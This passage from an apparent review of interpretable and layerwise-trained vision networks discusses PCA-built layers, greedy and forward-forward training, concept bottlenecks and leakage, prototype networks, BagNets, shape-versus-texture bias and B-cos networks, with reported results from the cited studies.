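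Yerxa and colleagues also trained two other versions of the network, which allow parts of the method to be assessed separately. One kept all three losses but let the error signal from later stages reach earlier ones. The other dropped the first two losses and was trained end to end on the third. In all three areas, both versions predicted the neurons' responses only slightly worse than the layerwise version did.

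Yerxa and colleagues cautiously conclude that blocking the gradients at least does no harm. The result also weakens the underconstraint argument. If the early stages fitted V1 and V2 because they had their own objectives, removing those objectives should have made the fit much worse. Most of the advantage over supervised training probably came from something all three versions shared, such as the videos or the type of loss. End-to-end training on a suitable objective may therefore constrain early layers quite well. The weak fit of supervised networks may be due more to the labels than to how far the early layers are from the loss.

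As another control in their behavioural tests, they froze one, two or three stages of the network and trained the remaining layers of AlexNet on labels. They then did the same with frozen stages whose weights were random.

| Frozen stages | Altered images: trained stages | Altered images: random stages | Error consistency: trained stages | Error consistency: random stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1% | 43.9% | 0.172 | 0.173 |
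| 2 | 48.5% | 39.5% | 0.186 | 0.169 |
| 3 | 45.3% | 32.8% | 0.165 | 0.136 |

A supervised AlexNet with nothing frozen scored 43.4% on the altered images and 0.165 for error consistency. Freezing one random stage raised consistency to 0.173, so a gain of that size isn't evidence for any particular training objective. The trained stages clearly helped accuracy, and with two of them frozen, the network beat every baseline on both measures. Freezing the third as well removed the advantage in consistency, perhaps only because too few layers remained to learn the categories. ImageNet accuracy was substantially lower than with supervised training.

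### Layers made of principal components

The Barlow Twins and manifold capacity losses only partly determine the weights, since training from different starting points can lead to different solutions. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, use an objective that almost completely determines them. Each layer keeps the combinations of its inputs that vary most across photographs. The objective comes from a version of *efficient coding*, the theory that a visual system should devote its limited resources to the most variable features of what it sees.

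Their network has 11 layers and uses the architecture of Guth and colleagues' scattering networks. They set the mixing weights one layer at a time, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs without their labels.

1. Apply nine fixed filters to every input channel: eight wavelets at different angles and one that blurs. Take the modulus of the wavelet outputs and rescale each channel.
2. Average each channel over all positions, so that every photograph gives one list of numbers.
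3. Compute the covariance of these numbers across the photographs.
4. Find the *principal components*. The first is the weighted sum of channels that varies most. Each later one varies as much as possible while being uncorrelated with those before it.
5. Use the top components as the layer's mixing weights, and go on to the next layer.

For two channels, the covariance might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

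The first principal component is then the sum of the channels divided by $\sqrt2$, with a variance of 8, and the second is their difference divided by $\sqrt2$, with a variance of 2. A layer that kept only the first would preserve 80% of the total variance.

This largely avoids the underconstraint problem, because the photographs determine the weights, apart from their signs, whenever no two components have the same variance. Networks built from different samples of 10,000 photographs also predicted brain activity about equally well. Guth and colleagues had already found that the directions of greatest variation accounted for much of what a trained scattering network learned, particularly in its early layers, so the method's success is less surprising.

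However, a component can have a known origin and still lack a clear meaning. Suppose the first channel in the example responds to fur and the second to grass, and the two often appear together. The first principal component is then "fur plus grass", a mixture that the objective itself creates.

### How recognisable the features are

The images that most strongly activated the network's channels progressed from edges and colours in the early layers to textures, shapes and objects in the later ones. To test whether people could recognise what the last layer detects, Passi and colleagues ran a million photographs through the network. For each of the 50 channels with the highest variance, they picked the 48 photographs with the highest responses and the 48 with the lowest. A participant saw 24 photographs from one end of the range, then two other groups of 24, one from each end. The participant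 had to choose which group matched the first 24, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training of the 11-layer network | Images used | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, backpropagation | 1 million | 96% |
| Principal components in every layer | 10,000 | 87% |
| None (random weights) | 0 | 68% |
| Principal components in the last layer only | 10,000 | 60% |

Between 33 and 38 people took each version of the test. The bottom two rows show that the result depends on learning in the lower layers. Principal components of a random network's activity were harder to match than the network's own channels.

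All four networks have the same architecture, and the one in the top row, trained on a single error at the output, has the most recognisable features. A layer evidently doesn't need its own objective for people to recognise what its channels respond to, which counts against the hope that stated objectives will make layers easier to understand.

Several factors limit what we can conclude from the 9-point gap. The supervised network trained on a hundred times as many photographs, with labels identifying which ones belonged together. The last layer also feeds the classifier directly, so its channels probably separate familiar categories, which makes groups of photographs easy to match. The test didn't cover the middle layers, which end-to-end training constrains least.

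The test probably overstates how recognisable the channels are in every network in the table. It used only the most extreme photographs out of a million, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's predictions got much worse with less extreme ones. It also used only the channels with the most variance. In the principal-component network, people took longer to match channels that ranked lower in variance (a correlation of 0.37 between rank and response time), so the channels left out of the test may well be less recognisable.

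Passi and colleagues say that good classification still requires labels, and they recommend starting from the principal components and then training on labels. With 1,000 labelled photographs, networks trained this way predicted activity in the human visual cortex better than networks trained on labels alone, but with 10,000 the two did about equally well. If training on labels changes a layer, that layer loses its exact derivation, as ReduNet's layers do after backpropagation. Freezing the early layers preserves their derivation, and freezing the first five as principal components reduced accuracy only slightly on a smaller classification task.

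### Successive subspace learning

Kuo and colleagues had been building image classifiers from principal components for several years. *Successive Subspace Learning* (Rouhsedaghat, Azizi and colleagues, 2021) describes the approach, which learns features without labels and uses labels only in a separate decision step. Each level of the PixelHop++ version works as follows.

1. Cut the input into small overlapping patches, for example 3×3.
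2. Use a filter with nine equal weights to record each patch's average.
3. Subtract the average and compute the principal components of what remains, which gives eight more filters.
4. Measure each filter's *energy*, its share of the variation between patches. Discard the weakest channels, keep the middling ones as finished features, and pass the strongest to the next level.

With thresholds of 1% and 10%, for instance, a channel with 30% of the energy would go on to the next level, one with 4% would stay as a feature, and one with 0.2% would be discarded. *PixelHop* (2019) reports that the filters of an earlier version stabilized after about 1,000 training images in the first two levels and 2,500 in the last two.

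Each channel passed to the next level gets its own set of filters there, so the channels form a tree. This makes a deep feature much easier to trace than in an ordinary network. A third-level channel comes from one second-level channel, which comes from one first-level channel, whereas a third-layer unit in AlexNet can draw on hundreds of inputs.

Kuo and colleagues treat the tree's channels separately because they are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated channels can still be informative in combination. A corner, for example, is a horizontal edge and a vertical edge in the same place. If different channels detect the two edges, only the classifier at the end can combine them. Such a tree would have no counterpart to InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, which joins eyes, fur and snouts over several layers.

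Rouhsedaghat and colleagues mostly report results on small problems, such as judging gender from low-resolution faces, where the models do well with few parameters and little training data. The approach is still used in medicine. *Interpretable and backpropagation-free Green Learning for efficient multi-task echocardiographic segmentation and classification* (2026) applies four such levels to ultrasound videos of the heart. It calls the resulting features interpretable because each level is a linear decomposition of a small neighbourhood. This describes the calculation accurately, but a cardiologist would still have to find out how a fourth-level channel relates to the heart.

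### Training each layer to classify

Principal components preserve variation whether or not it helps to tell dogs from cats. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018) instead train each layer to classify images. They too start from the observation that a single objective at the output only indirectly specifies what the middle layers should do.

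They train the first layer together with a small auxiliary classifier that predicts the label from the layer's output. Once the layer is trained, they freeze it, discard the classifier, and train a second layer on the first layer's output, with a new classifier. They repeat this up to the last layer. The method is *greedy* because it optimizes each layer for its own classifier, regardless of whether the layer's output is useful to later layers.

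In the simplest version, the auxiliary classifier is linear, so each layer is trained to make the classes easier to separate by a weighted sum. Alain and Bengio used probes to show that this also happens gradually in networks trained end to end, though only as a by-product. Belilovsky and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a layer can always be added without increasing the training error.

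Other versions put one or two extra convolutional layers inside the auxiliary classifier.

| Network | Auxiliary classifier | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 greedy layers | Linear | 58.1% |
| 8 greedy layers | One extra layer | 65.7% |
| 8 greedy layers | Two extra layers | 69.7% |
| VGG-11, greedy | Two extra layers | 67.6% |
| VGG-11, end to end | None | 67.9% |
| AlexNet, end to end | None | 56.5% |

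Greedy training therefore reached AlexNet's accuracy with the simplest objective, and with a more complicated one it matched VGG-11 trained end to end. These results suggest that layers don't have to be trained jointly for a network to perform well, at least at the scale of VGG. Belilovsky and colleagues didn't test the method on residual networks, which are more accurate.

In the more accurate versions, each layer's purpose is less clear. With two extra layers in the classifier, a layer no longer has to separate the classes itself. It is trained to produce whatever those two layers can best use, so the problem of end-to-end training returns on a smaller scale. The gain in accuracy from 58.1% to 69.7% is a rough measure of how much this freedom helps.

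A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests why deeper auxiliary classifiers help. Belilovsky and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could separate the classes after each layer. Networks trained with deeper auxiliary classifiers improved more slowly in the early layers than those trained with linear ones, but they levelled off later and ended higher. When a layer separates the classes as much as it can straight away, it apparently discards information that later layers could have used to separate them better.

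### Forward-forward training

Greedy training still uses backpropagation inside each stage and its auxiliary classifier. The *forward-forward* algorithm, which Hinton proposed in 2022, gives each layer an objective that it can evaluate from its own activity. As *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) describes it, the network processes real data in one pass and corrupted or artificial data in another. Each layer adjusts its weights to be more active in the first case than in the second. A layer with activities $y_j$ estimates the probability that its input is real as

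$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_j y_j^2 - \theta\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\theta$ is a threshold. The sum of squares is the layer's *goodness*. With $\theta = 4$, a layer of two units with activities of 1 and 2 has a goodness of 5 and gives a probability of 0.73. If both activities are 1, the goodness is 2 and the probability 0.12.

The method has been less accurate than backpropagation on most image tasks. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) replace the corrupted images with pairs of inputs added together. They train each layer to be active when both inputs come from the same class and inactive otherwise. Each class also has its own group of units.

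| Dataset | Tang and colleagues | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 87.9% |
| STL-10 | 68.4% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Tang and colleagues call these the best results for a forward-forward method, but two months earlier *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) had reported 70.8% on CIFAR-100, slightly above its own backpropagation baseline of 70.2%. That method considers how channels vary together as well as how active they are. The gap on small images therefore isn't inherent in local training. ImageNet has been much harder. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) lists a forward-forward VGG-16 that reached 25.7% when trained from scratch, far below the 67.6% that Belilovsky and colleagues reached with a greedy VGG-11.

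Tang and colleagues also propose that local learning rules should produce units with a single meaning, because these rules resemble those of the brain. They trained three forward-forward layers on the output of CLIP and found a first-layer unit for eggnog, a second-layer unit for things that fasten, such as padlocks and knots, and a third-layer unit for water in the background. To score 430 units, they had a language model write a one-sentence explanation of the 20 images that activated each unit most. Two language models judged that the explanations fitted about 83% of the images.

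This is weak evidence for the proposal. Tang and colleagues scored only units whose top images were already alike, and they judged each explanation on the same images that the language model had used to write it. They did not compare these units with units from the same layers trained by backpropagation, so the units' clarity could come from CLIP, from the separate groups for each class, or from the selection of units. Their evidence for the increase in abstraction consists of examples.

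### Likeness to the brain and interpretability

Much of the research on layerwise training aims to explain the brain, where backpropagation through many areas seems implausible. Knowing that a layer resembles V2 doesn't mean we understand the layer, because neuroscientists don't fully understand V2. A network that reproduced V2 perfectly would be as hard to explain as V2 itself, although much easier to experiment on. Parthasarathy and colleagues seem to agree, since they hope that studying LCL-V2's features will reveal how V2 is organised.

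The usual measure of a layer's similarity to the cortex also doesn't capture much of what makes the layer readable. It uses linear regression to predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of many units, so rotating the layer's axes would leave the predictions essentially unchanged. Bau and colleagues' rotated version of AlexNet's fifth layer would therefore score about as well as the original, even though it matched far fewer concepts.

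Yerxa and colleagues partly address this by limiting the regression to between 5 and 1,000 units. With only a few units, trained networks were easier to distinguish from random ones, which suggests that training concentrates the relevant information in particular units. This version of the test does depend on the axes, but it shows only that a few units behave like a neuron, which may be as hard to name as the units are.

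Local training isn't necessary for likeness to the brain either. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) trained a network on videos, with each level learning to predict its own next input. They compared it with brain scans of seven visual regions in people looking at photographs. The locally trained version was significantly closer to the scans than ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt in 7 of 14 comparisons and never significantly further. Two versions trained by backpropagation did about as well, with 16 wins and 2 losses in 28 comparisons. All three were less useful than ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt for recognising actions in videos. As in Yerxa and colleagues' experiment, the architecture and the type of objective seem to matter more than where the gradients stop.

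Conversely, a layer can be readable without any claim to resemble the brain. *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection* (2025) gives every layer a target made from two parts, one computed from the layer's input and one from the correct label, and then solves for the weights with a formula. Because we know how the target is built, we can work backwards from a layer's activity, subtracting the part that came from the input, to get an estimate of the label that a person can read as the layer's prediction. On small images of clothing, these predictions were more accurate in later layers than in early ones. They show which label a layer predicts for a given image, much as a linear probe would, but they don't identify the features that led to the prediction.

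## Making the intermediate steps readable

Knowing a layer's exact objective doesn't necessarily tell us what its units detect. A more direct approach is to choose which intermediate results a person should be able to read, then build the network so that its answer depends only on those results.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for this approach, mainly about decisions such as bail and medical diagnosis. Rudin contrasts an interpretable model, whose calculation a person can follow, with a black box that someone explains afterwards. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It can't imitate the original perfectly, or nobody would need the original. If it matches the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and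 the user can't tell when.

A model that imitates another well may still reach its answers in a different way. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. A second model that used race could imitate it quite well, and anyone relying on the second model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first used race too. Heat maps show which pixels influenced an answer, but not how the network used them. Rudin shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

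Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. The best evidence against it comes from tabular data with meaningful variables. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. Rudin also argues that a limited amount of data usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which together form the *Rashomon set*. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model.

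One reply is that the argument about imitations doesn't apply to every explanation of a trained network. For example, the account of InceptionV1's curve detectors refers to the network's own weights, and researchers can test it by editing those weights. The argument applies better to transcoders, which are second models in Rudin's sense. Replacing all of one CLIP model's MLP blocks with transcoders lowered its accuracy considerably.

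The Rashomon argument is also less convincing for photographs. An accurate interpretable model may exist without anyone being able to find it, and Rudin accepts that the search can be very hard. A single pixel has no useful meaning, so an image model must first compute quantities that have one. Rudin grants that interpretability has no clear definition in computer vision and suggests choosing one for each application. The designs below use different definitions.

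### Concept bottlenecks

Network Dissection looks for named concepts in a network after training. A *concept bottleneck* instead assigns a concept to each unit of one layer beforehand. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the calculation in two steps:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

The first step, $g$, turns the image $x$ into a list of concept scores $\hat c$. The second, $f$, predicts the label $\hat y$ from those scores alone. Almost any network can take this form if one of its layers has as many units as there are concepts, but someone has to label the concepts in the training images.

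Take two North American birds whose males are both red. The scarlet tanager has black wings and the summer tanager has red ones. Let $b$, $k$ and $r$ be the scores for a red body, black wings and red wings, and suppose that $f$ computes

$$s_{\text{scarlet}} = 2b + 3k, \qquad s_{\text{summer}} = 2b + 3r.$$

In a badly lit photograph of a scarlet tanager, $g$ gives $b = 0.9$, $k = 0.2$ and $r = 0.7$. The scarlet tanager scores 2.4 and the other species scores 3.9, so the network gives the wrong answer. If a person sees that the wings are black and sets $k = 1$ and $r = 0$, the scores become 4.8 and 1.8, and the network gives the correct answer.

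Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two steps, using photographs of 200 bird species and 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. *Independent* training fits $f$ to the true concepts, *sequential* training fits it to the scores from a finished $g$, and *joint* training adjusts both steps together to reduce

$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}.$$

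| Training | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

The bottleneck therefore lowered accuracy on birds by at least 2.4 percentage points. On knee X-rays it didn't lower it, and the joint version was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Radiologists use those same concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis, so they leave out little relevant information. The probe's higher error supports Rudin's preference for building concepts into the network, since an ordinary network didn't represent them as clearly.

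The bottleneck also made the bird classifier more robust to changes in background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's test error was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Several species share each attribute, so the background was a less reliable clue to an attribute than to a species.

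*Discover-then-Name* (2024) takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP and names them automatically. For a classifier of land birds and water birds, the researchers sorted the main concepts into those about birds and those about other things, so they could remove either kind.

### What corrections show

In Koh and colleagues' tests, a program rather than a person supplied the true concept values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. Corrections also helped on birds, though only several together made a large difference. *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (2023) reports that corrections raised a bird bottleneck model's accuracy from 80.0% to 89.4%.

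The bird results are probably too optimistic. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attribute labels, decided by majority vote, because the original annotations were noisy. Correcting an attribute therefore meant supplying the species' typical value, which partly revealed the species. They limited the problem by correcting only attributes visible in the photograph, but they acknowledge that real experts would make mistakes and that birds of one species vary.

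Correcting the concept scores can also make predictions worse. When joint training on the X-rays gave the concepts too little weight, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error, because the second step had learned to use scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

### Concept scores that carry other information

This problem is called *leakage*. Suppose two species both have curved beaks, but $g$ gives one a "curved beak" score of 0.8 and the other 0.9. The second step can then use the score to tell them apart, even though both have curved beaks.

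Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much this matters on the same bird photographs. They trained classifiers on the attributes annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best of these identified 37.5% of the birds, while a jointly trained bottleneck identified 72.6%. The gap is large, although 37.5% isn't a strict limit because the annotations contain errors and omit fine gradations.

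The species-wide labels are part of the cause. They agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet bottlenecks predict them with about 95% accuracy. A network can do this by recognising the species and giving its typical attributes, including some that the photograph doesn't show. Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't solve the problem, because the list of typical attributes can identify the species.

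To find out where the extra information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores.

| Region available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33-pixel patch | 90.4% | 42.8% |
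| 17-pixel patch | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel patch | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the information about species evidently came from outside the patch where one would look for the attribute. That doesn't explain the whole decline, because a small patch may also contain too little of a wing to show its pattern. When the researchers trained the 33-pixel version jointly on species labels, species accuracy rose to 55% but concept accuracy fell to 71%.

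Even with small patches, a score could come from the wrong part of the bird. With species-wide labels, the 33-pixel network's strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. It often used the head as evidence for the colour of the wings or tail. With labels specific to each photograph, the results were more even, at 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

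Some bottlenecks, such as *concept embedding models*, compute a score for each concept but pass a list of numbers for each concept to the second step instead. One such model was 76.9% accurate, while a linear classifier given only its concept scores was 69.7% accurate. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone checking the scores would often have missed why the prediction changed.

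### Prototype networks

A *prototype network* compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, and these comparisons explain its answer. Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues developed one version.

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a list of features $h(x,y)$ at each position.
2. The prototype layer compares these with stored features $p_m$, each taken from a patch of a training image, and finds the closest position for each prototype.
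3. The network converts each distance into a similarity and adds up the similarities, weighted by class.

With $q$ for a function that falls as the distance grows, the score of class $c$ is

$$S_c = \sum_m w_{c,m}\; q\Big(\min_{x,y}\lVert h(x,y) - p_m\rVert\Big).$$

In Rudin's example, the network labels a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble patches from other photographs of that species. It outputs the label and the matching pairs of patches. The network adds up these similarities to choose the label, so the explanation shows its actual calculation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

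The weak point is the distance used to compare patches. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, point out that two patches can have similar features without looking similar to a person. Some of Feather and colleagues' metamers even look like noise, yet produce almost the same late-layer activity as a photograph. So when a network matches two sparrow heads, it may be matching something other than the shape or colouring that a person would naturally assume.

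The location can also mislead. In a deep network, the features at one position may depend on most of the image, so the patch shown may not be what produced the match. Rudin's objection to heat maps also applies to prototypes, because knowing which two patches matched doesn't tell us how they are alike.

### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge's own design removes the doubt about location. A *BagNet* is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace many of the 3×3 ones, so that no feature can depend on more than a small patch of the image. (Saralajew and colleagues used BagNets for their patch experiments.) A linear classifier scores each patch for every class, and the network averages the scores over all $N$ patches:

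$$S_c = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_c \cdot h(\text{patch}_n).$$

The network takes a photograph and outputs a label and an exact map of how much each patch contributed to that label. The positions of the patches don't affect the label, so five separate wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than one complete bicycle.

A network can classify ImageNet images using a surprisingly small part of each image at a time. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) lists the following accuracies.

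| Patch width | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 70.0% |
| 17 pixels | 80.3% |
| 33 pixels | 86.4% |
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | 92.9% |

Brendel and Bethge report slightly higher figures for the two larger sizes, 80.5% and 87.6%, and note that 17-pixel patches are enough to match AlexNet. BagNets lose speed as well as accuracy, processing about 155 images a second compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

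The maps showed that some classifications relied on odd features. Fingers against a greenish background counted as evidence for a tench, because many training photographs of tench show an angler holding the fish. In one photograph, pieces of green cucumber led a BagNet to mistake a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple. VGG-16, an ordinary network, also misclassified that photograph.

Ordinary networks seem to rely on much the same patches as BagNets. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that a BagNet's map marked as most important, and ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to between 0.26 and 0.29. When they instead chose the squares with four standard attribution methods, the probability fell only to between 0.38 and 0.55, even though those methods had access to ResNet-50's weights. However, deeper networks depended more than VGG-16 on combinations of distant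 parts.

### Edges, parts and whole objects

According to a familiar account, early layers detect edges, middle layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and later layers combine the parts into objects. BagNets do well on ImageNet without the last step. To test what ordinary networks do, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

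When shape and texture conflicted, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that named either one. The rate was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for InceptionV1, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. InceptionV1's car detector combines parts in the right arrangement, but these results suggest that such circuits don't usually determine the answer when texture conflicts with shape.

The preference for texture came from the training data more than from the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% top-5 accuracy on the repainted images, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50.

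Researchers have since questioned whether "texture" is the right word. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that texture in the conflicting images covers the background as well as the object, and that the supposed textures contain pieces of shape. They removed one cue at a time instead of setting the two against each other. They smoothed away texture while keeping edges, or disrupted shape by cutting the photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

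| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3×3 grid shuffled | 6×6 grid shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| Vision transformer | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. This is compatible with BagNets, since a 33-pixel patch can contain an ear. The squares of the 6×6 grid are only 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them would cut through nearly every such patch. Shuffling also adds artificial edges, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

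Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often couldn't agree on the texture in the conflicting images. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, they measured ResNet-50's preference for texture as 0.49 on new images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture, compared with 0.77 on the conflicting images. The new images contain no conflict, so the two figures measure different things. A network could recognise both cues equally well when they appear separately and still favour texture when they disagree.

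### Whether newer models use the arrangement of parts

Burgert and colleagues' results suggest that better training brings networks closer to people. But the shuffled 3×3 grid barely affected people either, so it is a poor test of whether a network uses the whole shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues devised a stricter test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They generated sets of 16 squares that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model scores only if it recognises both objects. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

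Scores varied widely across the 86 models. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 23.6%, while a transformer of the same size from SigLIP, which learned by matching images with text, scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were nearly equal, at 76.4% and 75.0%. BagNets scored close to chance. Training on repainted images greatly increased a network's preference for shape over texture but hardly changed its score, so that preference isn't good evidence that a network combines parts into wholes.

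Doshi and colleagues also found where the combining happens in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. They limited attention in one block at a time so each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away. The score dropped most when they did this in the middle blocks. Blocking the nearby patches instead made little difference. The middle layers of this model therefore relate distant parts to one another, consistent with the familiar account. That account fits models like DINOv2 and SigLIP better than the older networks it originally described.

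Larger models don't always choose shape more often. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that their model came closer to the human preference for shape than any earlier model. But among models that answer questions about images, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the language model's size had no clear effect. One InstructBLIP model chose the shape 68.2% of the time, while GPT-4V (2023) had one of the lowest rates in the study.

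### Constraining the layers underneath

Concept bottlenecks, prototype networks and BagNets all put one readable step on top of an opaque deep network. Koh and colleagues' bird model computes its concept scores with Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1. Training it to predict 112 attributes is still end-to-end training, so its middle layers are as hard to explain as before. BagNets restrict each feature to one patch of the image, but they don't constrain how the layers compute 2,048 features from that patch.

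One approach is to train each filter to respond to a single object part. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) adds a loss to each filter in the top convolutional layers. The loss compares the filter's feature map with a set of templates, each with a single peak at a different position, and with one further template that is low everywhere. The loss is lower when the map matches a single-peak template on images of one category and the low template on all other images. To reduce the loss, a filter that responds to both the head and the legs of a cat would have to specialise in one of them.

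Zhang and colleagues' method needs no labels for parts, so a person still has to look at images to find out which part a filter detects. Each filter may respond to only one category, so cars and buses can't share a wheel filter. The researchers expect some loss of accuracy, and they left out residual networks because skip connections tend to mix the patterns of different filters.

*B-cos networks*, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, constrain every layer. Instead of the usual weighted sum $w \cdot x$, a B-cos unit, whose weights have length 1, computes

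$$|\cos\theta|^{B-1}\; w\cdot x,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the input. With $B = 2$ and an input of length 1, a perfect match gives 1 in both cases. At an angle of 60 degrees, the ordinary unit gives 0.5 and the B-cos unit only 0.25. A unit can therefore respond strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, which pushes training to align the weights with useful patterns.

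For any one image, the whole network then amounts to a single linear calculation, $y = W(x)\,x$. Each pixel's contribution to a class is an exact term in a sum, so the resulting map isn't an approximation of the kind Rudin criticises. But because the map summarises all the layers at once, it can show that the pixels of a dog's ear raised the score for "dog" without showing which layer detected the ear, or whether any unit did.

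Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, try to make the feature maps readable at every depth. Their 24-layer network has about six maps for each class on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and it averages those maps to score the class. To keep each map's meaning from changing abruptly, layer $l$ mostly copies the layer before it:

$$X_l = \max\!\Big(0,\; \big(1 - \tfrac1l\big)X_{l-1} + \tfrac1l \tanh F(X_{l-1})\Big).$$

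Here $F$ is an ordinary convolutional block. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so the tenth layer can add or subtract at most 0.1 at any position. The network was 81.8% accurate on ImageNet-100. ResNet-18 reached 83.4% with a standard training recipe and 77.7% with the same simple training as the new network.

In a photograph of a stork, the stork maps responded to the grass in the early layers, and from the twelfth layer on they mostly picked out the bird. This gives a rough idea of how much depth the network needs to separate a stork from its background. However, Farvardin and Chapman prove only that the maps change gradually, and they could still change completely over 24 layers. A map that ends up as evidence for "stork" may detect something else entirely in the fifth layer. The block $F$ also mixes all the maps freely, so finding out how the network recognises a beak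 would still require tracing its weights.
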